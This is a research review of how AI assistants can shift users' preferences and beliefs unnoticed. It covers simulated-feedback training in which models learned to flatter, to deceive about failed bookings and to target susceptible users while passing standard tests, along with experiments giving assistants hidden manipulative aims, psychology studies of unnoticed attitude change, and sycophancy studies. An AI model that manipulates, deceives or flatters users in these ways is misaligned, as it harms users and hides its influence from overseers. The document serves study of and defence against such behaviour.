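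Under myopic reward, the system does not try to shape Ruth's preferences in January. But if they had already been shaped when she arrived, myopic reward would favour keeping them that way, by 9 to 4. Privileged reward, which judges outcomes by the preferences of one chosen self, works well if someone picks the right self, but it doesn't solve the original problem of which self to pick.

### Requiring both selves to agree

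A more cautious approach is to act only when both selves agree on the best option. This approach can't settle the example, because earlier Ruth prefers being left alone, by 36 to 18, and shaped Ruth prefers being shaped, by 54 to 24. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

ParetoUD breaks the deadlock by making inaction the default. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, ParetoUD selects one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. Earlier Ruth rates the shaping below doing nothing, which rules it out. Doing nothing always meets the condition, so the assistant leaves her alone.

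The result depends on which default the options are compared with. If the default were continuing the service Ruth already has in June, shaped Ruth could veto a return to her old life in the same way. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a chat assistant, which has to give some reply. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and think developers should be especially careful about influence in such cases.

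ParetoUD also blocks welcome changes. Daniel, the boy who learned to love string quartets, could have given the same ratings as Ruth. He would have rated a life without quartets 6 and a life full of them 3 at fourteen, then 4 and 9 at seventeen. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch but is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, including the scores, so no objective that uses only this structure can allow the trainer's nudges while ruling out the conspiracy theories.

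One reply is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the influence was covert. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description might distinguish them, but doubt that developers could elicit and represent everything relevant. Their model also has no direct way for a person to score the change in herself, only each step.

These difficulties arise even when the developer knows all four of Ruth's ratings. But a company whose assistant shaped her would see only a 3 in January and 9s from February onwards. It would not see the 6 she would have given if left alone, or what either self thinks of the other's life. The ratings would look like those of a product that improved after a poor first month.

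The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Matching an objective to a real training method also depends on simplifying assumptions, including that the system's inputs reveal enough about the user's cognitive state. Ordinary training on human feedback resembles final reward if a step is one word, but myopic reward if a step is one reply.

### Training language models on simulated approval

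Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to exploit users who approve of the wrong things. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards highly rated conversations and away from low-rated ones, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising.

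The experiments used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval.

| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
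| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although it went against the model's earlier safety training. The training method only reinforced whichever of the model's own varied replies scored well, with no special means of searching for harmful ones. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

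Few real users would approve of a therapist recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users were independent-minded and rewarded sound advice. The rest had profiles suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, the model responded in opposite ways to two users who described the same problem and differed only in their character traits. The model could also target susceptible users through other consistent differences when their profiles did not call them gullible.

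This pattern is hard to find through user reports. If a company surveyed 1,000 such users, about 980 would truthfully say that the advice was good, and the other 20 would approve of advice that harmed them. The average rating would be excellent, and nobody would complain. The company would have to look at the susceptible users separately, but it may not know who they are.

### Missed by tests and made worse by remedies

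The researchers then ran standard tests on the trained models, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users, the difference from the original model disappeared. This is probably because general test questions contain none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, though in this case nobody planted it deliberately.

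Checking conversations like those used in training worked better. A language model judge could detect the open encouragement in the therapy and political settings, though it sometimes missed the subtler steering in the other two. Outside evaluators may be unable to run this check because they don't have the training conversations.

Mixing examples from public safety datasets into the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

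Another remedy was to have a language model filter out harmful conversations before the assistant learned from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to nudging users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A user who turns up at the airport without a ticket will find out about the lie and can complain, but someone who decides to stay at home may never suspect that a technical fault was behind the advice.

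The models' explanations were also an unreliable check. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of intent.

### What simulated users leave out

Williams and colleagues set the share of susceptible users at 2% and decided in advance how their simulated users would respond to harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows what training does when some users reward such advice, but not how many real users would. The researchers acknowledge that the advice scenario, in which users who take harmful actions go on to have good experiences, is unrealistic.

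The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, too short to represent anything like Ruth's six months. The susceptible users had their weaknesses from the start, and the model learned to exploit them. The experiment did not test for lasting changes in what a person values, which are the kind that Carroll and colleagues' model concerns. Real users, unlike the simulated ones, can regret the advice a month later or talk it over with a sister. Some might then complain, though others might by then have become more attached to the assistant. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The researchers attribute this to their weak method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test this.

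They did not repeat the experiment with real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that the problem extends beyond simulations. In that study, training on human feedback led models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The evaluators judged answers to factual questions and computer code, which can be checked afterwards. Han and colleagues' live test at Meta also involved real users, but it produced needless goodbyes, which users can easily see and which are a much milder failure than encouraging someone to take drugs.

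## Psychology experiments on noticing one's own changed attitudes

Unlike simulated users, real people can try to compare what they think now with what they used to think. Since at least 1970, psychologists have tested how well people do this, in experiments that involve no AI. Researchers typically record people's opinions, try to change them, and then ask what they used to think or what influenced them. The researchers have the original answers and know who received which treatment, so they can check what people tell them, which nobody could do with Ruth's survey answer.

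### Remembering an earlier opinion

People who write an essay against their own view, and believe they chose freely to write it, usually move towards the essay's position. Bem and McConnell (1970) used this standard method to change people's attitudes, then asked participants what they had thought a week earlier, when they first gave their opinion. According to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the control group remembered accurately, but the people whose opinions had changed said they had already held their new opinion a week before.

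Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), who asked high school students about 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, joined each group with prepared arguments for the other side. Opponents of busing moved sharply towards it, and most supporters turned against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and told them that they would check. Students in a control group recalled theirs accurately. But the original supporters remembered having opposed busing on average, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it.

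No student said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought. Ruth's survey answer was similar, so a person can give an answer like hers after a reversal they haven't noticed.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured the size of the error. Early in a semester, they asked psychology students to rate from 1 to 9 how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited back students with clear views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9). Six to eleven weeks later, 128 students in one experiment and 117 in another read an article of about 1,900 words on research that either supported or opposed their view. In the same session, they gave their current view and then tried to reproduce their original answer. In the averages below, 1 is the strongest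 form of a student's original view and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite view.

| Article | Original answer | Answer after reading | Original answer as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed their view, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Supported their view, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Opposed their view, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supported their view, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

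Students who read an opposing article moved by 1.79 points in the first experiment and 1.74 in the second. By their own recollection, they had moved only 0.44 points each time, about a quarter of the real change. Some of this error has nothing to do with persuasion, because people selected for strong answers tend to answer more mildly the next time anyway. Even students who read a supportive article remembered their original answers as 0.42 points milder than they were. If we allow for this, the memories of students who read an opposing article still shifted roughly two-thirds as much as their opinions.

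Students who understood the article well were no better at remembering their old views. Wolfe and Williams measured understanding in several ways, including how well students could recognise sentences from the article and list its arguments. They warn against reading too much into this finding, but it gives no reason to think that reading the assistant's replies attentively would help Ruth notice a change in herself.

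One explanation is that people reconstruct an old opinion instead of retrieving it. Ross proposed in 1989 that they start from what they think now and consider whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume they haven't, they "remember" their present view. On this theory, someone who expects to have changed can also remember a larger change than there was. Wolfe and Williams point to studies in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy. The readers often said that their views had hardened, but comparisons of their answers before and after tended not to show it. A company that asks users whether its assistant has changed them could therefore get false reports of change as well as miss real changes.

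Another explanation is that the students had little to remember. Few of them had children, and some may have made up their first answer on the spot. Ruth has known her brother all her life, so she should find it easier to remember her old opinion of him. *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) similarly suggests that the influence of present cues depends on how accessible the original attitude is. But knowing someone well may not prevent such errors. Wolfe and Williams cite research that found similar ones in people's memories of how satisfied they had been with someone they were dating.

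### Naming the cause

Nisbett and Wilson used the experiments on essays and busing in a broader argument that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, using general ideas about what usually causes what. Their answers tend to be right if the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

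In an experiment that Maier published in 1931, participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even when he pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned this hint. Maier had first given some participants a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these participants said that the useless hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

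Nisbett and Schachter (1966) gave some people a dummy pill before a series of increasingly strong electric shocks and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling, which are also common reactions to shock. People who could blame the pill for these symptoms tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. When interviewed afterwards, only 3 of 12 people in the pill group said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical explanation for their tolerance was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the researchers explained their theory, people typically found it interesting and thought many others would react that way, but said that they themselves had not. Users warned about flattering assistants might similarly accept that the warning applies to other people but not to themselves.

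The researchers' theory about the pill could be wrong, in which case the participants were right to reject it. Nisbett and Wilson reply that the experiment still shows that something about the pill instructions made a difference, whatever the mental process was. Most participants did not attribute any effect to the pill.

An overall opinion can also affect people's judgements of details. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed people one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Viewers of the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while viewers of the cold one found them irritating. This limits how far an analyst can rely on a changed user's reports of details. Ruth may still be right about dates, but her new opinion of her brother may affect how she describes the way he spoke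 to her.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, whether Ruth blames the assistant depends mainly on whether it seems to her a likely cause. It may not occur to her that being agreed with could change her mind, but news stories about sycophantic assistants could make that explanation more plausible to her, whether or not it was true.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Other psychologists have tested whether people notice when their answers are secretly switched. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these experiments, which Johansson and Hall published in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenters used a card trick to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these switches at the time and had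 still not reported 70% of them after the experiment. Researchers call this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness". Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

The effect also occurs with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a lightly glued slip came away and revealed reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings, so someone who had strongly opposed monitoring now appeared to have strongly supported it. The researchers then asked participants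 to read out and explain three of their answers, including two to reversed statements.

Participants caught about 47% of the reversals, most of them immediately. But 69% of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Independent raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged which position each person was defending. When a participant had missed a reversal, the raters' judgements closely matched the altered answer.

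People were more likely to notice a reversal if their answer was more extreme, but even when answers were at the very ends of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Among people who described themselves as politically active, those who had rated current controversies noticed more reversals than those who had rated general principles. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others. This suggests that a company could not identify users who would resist influence just by asking how firm their convictions are.

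Almost none of the people who noticed a reversal suspected a trick. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. This explanation was wrong but reasonable, since they had filled in the form themselves and people do misread questionnaires. A user who finds that her opinion no longer fits what she remembers thinking may also blame her own confusion.

The researchers offered no arguments for the reversed opinions, so the participants had to supply their own. Ruth is in a similar position when the assistant restates her complaints in firmer words, except that she can read both versions on the screen.

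These experiments provide less evidence on whether such changes last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that earlier studies found that people liked the switched option more within seconds of choosing. Hall and colleagues suggest that the reversed moral opinions might have persisted if they had not explained the trick at the end, but their experiment did not test this.

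### Objections to the tests

People may know more about what influences them than some of these experiments suggest. In a 2014 critical review, Newell and Shanks argued that many supposed demonstrations of unconscious influence rely on weak tests of awareness. For example, a test may ask people about the wrong cause.

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study may have this fault. Researchers in a shopping centre asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of stockings. According to a blog post, *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, and none mentioned its position. Perhaps they examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected their choice only by setting the order in which they looked, and they could truthfully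 deny having chosen a pair for its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the study fail to identify what introspection should be able to report on.

Critics also reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that seemed to support the sceptical view. They found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes, and argued that researchers should ask when people have such access instead of whether they have it. Researchers were slow to take up Nisbett and Wilson's own question. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but reports no experimental research programme that continued its work.

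Some participants in the choice-blindness experiments may have noticed the switch and gone along with it out of politeness. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic involving food and drink, reports that the original face experiment works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen, which fits this explanation. In the survey experiment, the researcher summarised each altered answer aloud ("so you do agree that..."), which could have encouraged people to accept it. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by setting no time limit, saying that they had no political agenda, and afterwards giving people several chances to mention any suspicion. They report that people who had missed the switch seemed genuinely surprised to learn of it.

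The memory experiments are harder to explain away. The researchers asked about a specific answer that the person had given, and the students in the busing study knew that someone would check what they remembered. The control groups did well, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the errors. But a student could notice her mind changing as she read about spanking and still be unable to say whether she had started at 2 or 4. Wolfe and Williams did not ask students directly whether they had changed, because they considered memory of the earlier answer a more valid test. Their results show that people underestimate how much they have changed, but not how many people are unaware of having changed at all. The busing study is stronger evidence of complete unawareness, since none of the students said that the discussion had changed their position.

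### From one session to six months

In these experiments, people failed most consistently at the first step, noticing that their attitudes had changed. People whose opinions changed tended to remember the old opinion as close to the new one, and participants in the choice-blindness studies missed about half or more of the switches. People fail to trace a change to its cause in fewer kinds of cases, mainly when the cause is inconspicuous or seems unlikely. Someone who watched an advertisement and then wanted the product might well realize that the advertisement was the reason. The experiments provide little evidence on the later steps because they did not measure whether people who learned of a change would have wanted it undone or would have complained.

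Ruth's situation differs from the experiments in ways that could make a change easier or harder to notice. The students in the spanking study had to remember an answer from up to eleven weeks earlier, but they changed their minds in a single session and reported back before leaving. Ruth changed gradually over months while the assistant kept supplying new reasons to think badly of her brother, which should make the change harder for her to notice. But her opinion of her brother mattered far more to her than spanking did to most of the students, and it rested on years of memories. An old photograph or a call from her mother could remind her of what she used to feel, while the students had few such reminders.

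We therefore cannot use these percentages to estimate how many users of an assistant would miss a change in themselves, but they do give a reason to distrust a common kind of survey question, which asks people to recall an earlier attitude. If a company asked Ruth in June how she had felt about her brother in January, her answer would probably be too close to her opinion in June, and the company would underestimate how much she had changed. An answer recorded in January would avoid this problem, provided that she still used the rating scale in the same way in June.

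## Experiments with assistants that pursue a hidden aim

Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI assistants. They give an assistant a secret aim and randomly assign people to talk to it. They then measure how far people move towards that aim and compare this with what people say about the assistant.

### Good ratings for harmful advice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran an experiment of this kind with 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, which were either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a probable scam, a product over the buyer's budget, and one with a subscription that cost more in the long run. The harmful responses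 to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but with different instructions. The researchers told a neutral assistant to serve the user's interests. They promised a manipulative assistant 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. Another version had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

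| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: decisions that switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: users who called the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: users who mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: decisions that switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: users who called the assistant helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
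| Emotional problems: users who mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

For purchases with the neutral assistant, the paper's abstract gives the rate of harmful switches as 35.8%, while the results give it as 28.3%. Only the 28.3% figure adds up to 100% with the other outcomes.

Participants also rated how personalised, sound and informative their assistant was on ten-point scales. The scores did not differ significantly between the assistants. For emotional problems, the assistant with a hidden aim but no list of tactics scored slightly higher than the neutral one on all three scales. Each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of up to a point. The answers about helpfulness differed significantly in one case. Almost four in five buyers called the assistant with the list of tactics helpful, but more said this of the neutral one.

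Approval was therefore weak evidence in this experiment. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to have used the neutral assistant or the one with only a hidden aim. If the buyer calls the assistant helpful, the chance that it was the neutral one rises only from 50% to 53%. Complaints were rare but much better evidence. Of the 79 people who used the neutral assistant, 1 mentioned signs of influence, compared with 23 of the 154 who used a manipulative one. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives. A direct question might have revealed more suspicion, but it might also have caused some of it.

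Giving the assistant the list of tactics did not increase the harm, but more buyers noticed the assistant's influence. That increase could be due to chance. If it is real, complaints may be a better sign of clumsy manipulation than of harmful manipulation.

People may judge advice about an imaginary purchase less carefully than advice about their own lives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* used people's real opinions, and also asked what they thought of the assistant's motives. 488 adults in the United States rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were. Each then chose one of the topics where their belief and confidence were lowest, and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers had told the assistant to steer people towards a harmful aim without revealing it. For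 example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

Of these participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window. Their agreement with the statement the assistant was promoting rose by 15.3 points on average, from 37.5 to about 53. Yet they rated their trust in the assistant's good intentions at an average of 5.02 on a seven-point scale. They leaned slightly towards calling the advice biased (4.30), but people can notice that advice is biased without thinking that the adviser means harm.

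### Suggestions in one's own sentences

An assistant can also change people's opinions while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half.

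In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had received favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. Critical suggestions moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that opinionated writing assistants have changed people's minds on a range of social issues.

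Most users thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 10% noticed a slant when the suggestions supported their own view, and 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, about 34% agreed if the suggestions supported their view, but only about 20% if the suggestions contradicted it. So the users whose opinions the suggestions could have reversed were less likely to report any influence.

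Some of them may have been right. The average change in opinion was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so many participants probably didn't change their minds. Jakesch and colleagues could not tell which ones did, because they had not recorded anyone's opinion beforehand. They asked people at the end what they had thought before the task. Since they had assigned people at random, the groups should have given similar answers, but the suggestions had shifted these answers too. Wolfe and Williams found the same kind of recall error in students who had read about spanking.

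### Warnings during the conversation

The other 238 participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* talked to the same manipulative assistant through an interface called DISARM. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warned them that the assistant could be manipulative. The interface then put a small tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, including the earlier ones. If users clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect them, and described the hidden aim it might serve. In a pilot study, one user said the tags clarified "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

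| Average | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the hidden aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Increase in confidence (points out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in the assistant's good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| "The advice was biased" (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| "The advice was helpful" (1 to 7) | 4.74 | 3.70 |
| Intention to act on some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

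With disclosure, people moved 78% less towards the hidden aim. After adjusting for differences between topics, the researchers estimated the reduction at 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). People also rated the assistant and its advice less favourably on all ten measures.

Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by about the same amount in both groups, even though the warned group's opinions had barely moved and the other group's had moved 15 points towards a harmful aim. A company therefore couldn't identify manipulated users by asking them how sure they were.

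The experiment resembles the test proposed earlier for Ruth, in which some users see a notice about the assistant's lean and others don't. By Colburn's criterion, influence was covert if it mostly stops working once people can see it. But the warnings may not explain the whole effect. The researchers had told the assistant to back off when a user resisted, so any resistance the warnings prompted may also have reduced how much manipulation those users faced. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist, and answered accordingly.

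A more serious gap for the validity of reports is that nobody used DISARM with an honest assistant. We don't know whether its warning tags helped people recognise bad advice or just made them distrust whatever they read. If the tags would lower a good assistant's ratings just as much, they don't make it easier to tell good assistants from bad ones by their ratings.

### Few challenges to the assistant's motives

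The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages from the participants with disclosure. Participants went along with the conversation without resistance in 40.5% of the messages, disputed the content of the advice in 28.4%, and tried to redirect the assistant in 24.0%, for example by asking for alternatives. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%, with remarks such as "are you trying to manipulate me".

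The 4.6% figure slightly understates how often users sent challenges after being warned, because it includes messages sent before the first warning. If everyone sent three messages before the warning and all the challenges came after it, challenges would make up about 7% of the later messages. The researchers did not classify the messages of participants who received no disclosure, so they could not tell whether the warnings made challenges more common.

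People who went along with the assistant more often tended to move further towards its aim (a correlation of 0.28), while those who disputed its advice tended to move less. Challenging the assistant's motives had no reliable relationship with which way people moved, so a company that searched its conversations for accusations of manipulation would learn little about how many people had noticed or resisted it. These correlations don't show that any kind of reply protected people, since those who were hard to persuade may have argued more.

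DISARM handled much of the first two of the five steps to a valid complaint by pointing out the influence and tracing it to the assistant. Many participants then judged the assistant harshly in the survey, where its average score for being ethical was 2.81 out of 7, compared with 4.59 without disclosure. But they seldom said so during the conversation, even though they had no history with the assistant and little to lose by accusing it.

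### Learning the truth afterwards

At the end of the experiment, the researchers told all participants about the manipulation and the hidden aim, then asked them to rate the advice again. Participants who had received no disclosure during the conversation lowered their average rating for accuracy from 4.91 to 3.93 and for helpfulness from 4.74 to 4.09, and raised their rating for bias from 4.30 to 5.28, although only their knowledge of the advice's source had changed. Those who had received disclosure also rated the advice worse than before, but the change was generally smaller because they already knew much of this.

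Even after hearing the explanation, participants without disclosure rated the advice as more accurate, more helpful and less biased than the warned participants had before hearing the explanation. Perhaps the advice still seemed sound to them because it had changed what they believed. They may also have wanted to stay consistent with the ratings they had given a few minutes earlier, or lacked the detailed evidence that the other group had from the tags. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

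It also can't show whether learning the truth reversed the change in belief, because participants did not rate the original statement again. They may have thought less of the advice but still kept the opinion it gave them.

Both groups also became less likely to think that AI assistants in general are honest about their aims. But the belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell clearly only in the group with disclosure, from 4.61 to 4.18. In the other group it went from 4.60 to 4.54, although these participants had only just learned that an assistant had worked against them for a whole conversation.

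### Changed beliefs and changed behaviour

Participants in these experiments reported their beliefs or preferences, and sometimes their plans, but the researchers did not observe whether they acted on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured belief and behaviour separately in nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements to take. Some then talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one side, while others read cards that also favoured one side.

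After giving their views again, participants had two chances to act on them. One required only a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to consult an adviser. The other required them to spend money from the bonus they had earned, for example by donating to a campaign group. Participants learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Topic | Belief, compared with reading cards | Commitment in principle | Giving up money |
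|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | The assistant changed more views | More people committed | No significant difference |
| Finance | The assistant changed more views | No significant difference | More people committed |
| Health | Mixed results | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Changes in belief and behaviour did not reliably go together. In the experiments on policy and health, participants in India were more likely to make commitments than those elsewhere, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that surveyed only opinions could therefore miss an effect on what people do with their money. In Ruth's case, how often she visits her mother and what she says about her mother are separate evidence, and one cannot replace the other.

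The researchers also tested whether manipulative language predicted influence. They told one version of the assistant to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and fear. They gave another version only the covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of the techniques, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions' effects on participants did not differ significantly.

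Appeals to fear and guilt seemed to backfire, as they were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other people was associated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. Still, the result is relevant to Ruth, whose assistant never threatened her or made her feel guilty but did call her brother "toxic".

### Where disclosure might fail

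DISARM's large effect may not carry over to other kinds of warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias led people to give the biased advice too much weight or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. People may feel this pressure because rejecting the advice can look like calling the adviser dishonest, which they may mind less when the adviser is a machine.

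DISARM also pointed to particular phrases and named the aim behind them during the conversation. A general warning that an adviser may be biased gives people much less information, so they have to guess which claims to discount and by how much. The researchers tested all of DISARM's features together, so they don't know whether a simpler notice would have worked as well.

Warnings may be harder to use with a writing assistant than in a chat, although Jakesch and colleagues did not test any. In a chat, the assistant's arguments remain separate from the user's, so she can discount them later. In the writing experiment, participants wrote 63% of the sentences themselves and another 25% jointly with the assistant. The researchers suggest that people may infer their opinions partly from what they have written, which would also fit the older experiments in which people wrote essays against their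 own views. Learning that some suggestions were slanted would not change the fact that participants had made most of the argument themselves. Ruth's conversations partly resemble both settings, because the assistant gives opinions and also restates her own suspicions more firmly.

Even effective warnings require someone to know when to give them, and DISARM based its warnings on information that no user has. Before each reply, the assistant wrote a plan that named its tactic and hidden aim, and the interface turned this plan into tags. The researchers chose this design so that they could study the effect of warnings without also having to work out how to detect manipulation.

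The researchers tried to detect the manipulation from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model that classified the same replies reached a kappa of only 0.01 to 0.11 against their labels, so they gave up on this approach. If the researchers who designed the manipulation agreed only moderately on where it was, users are unlikely to find it reliably.

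A company could read its own models' plans, as the researchers did. But the plans in this experiment included a harmful aim because the researchers had supplied one. Ruth's assistant may have had no such aim, and any reasoning it wrote before replying might have mentioned only supporting her, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. If so, warnings based on that reasoning would not have alerted Ruth.

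## Experiments with flattering assistants

An assistant can change its users without having a secret aim. A sycophantic assistant, for example, changes users through behaviour that they reward. Several research groups have tested the effects of sycophancy by randomly assigning people to a flattering assistant or a less flattering one.

### Higher ratings and fewer apologies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum readers thought the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported that person. Each participant read either a reply that defended the behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third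 experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

Participants then rated how much they were in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship (for example, by apologising), and how good the replies were. The table compares the average ratings of people who received flattering replies and people who received critical ones.

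| Effect of flattering replies | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI, compared with 50% after a flattering one. In the experiment with real conflicts, people who had talked to the flattering assistant trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A company that chose between the two assistants by such ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise.

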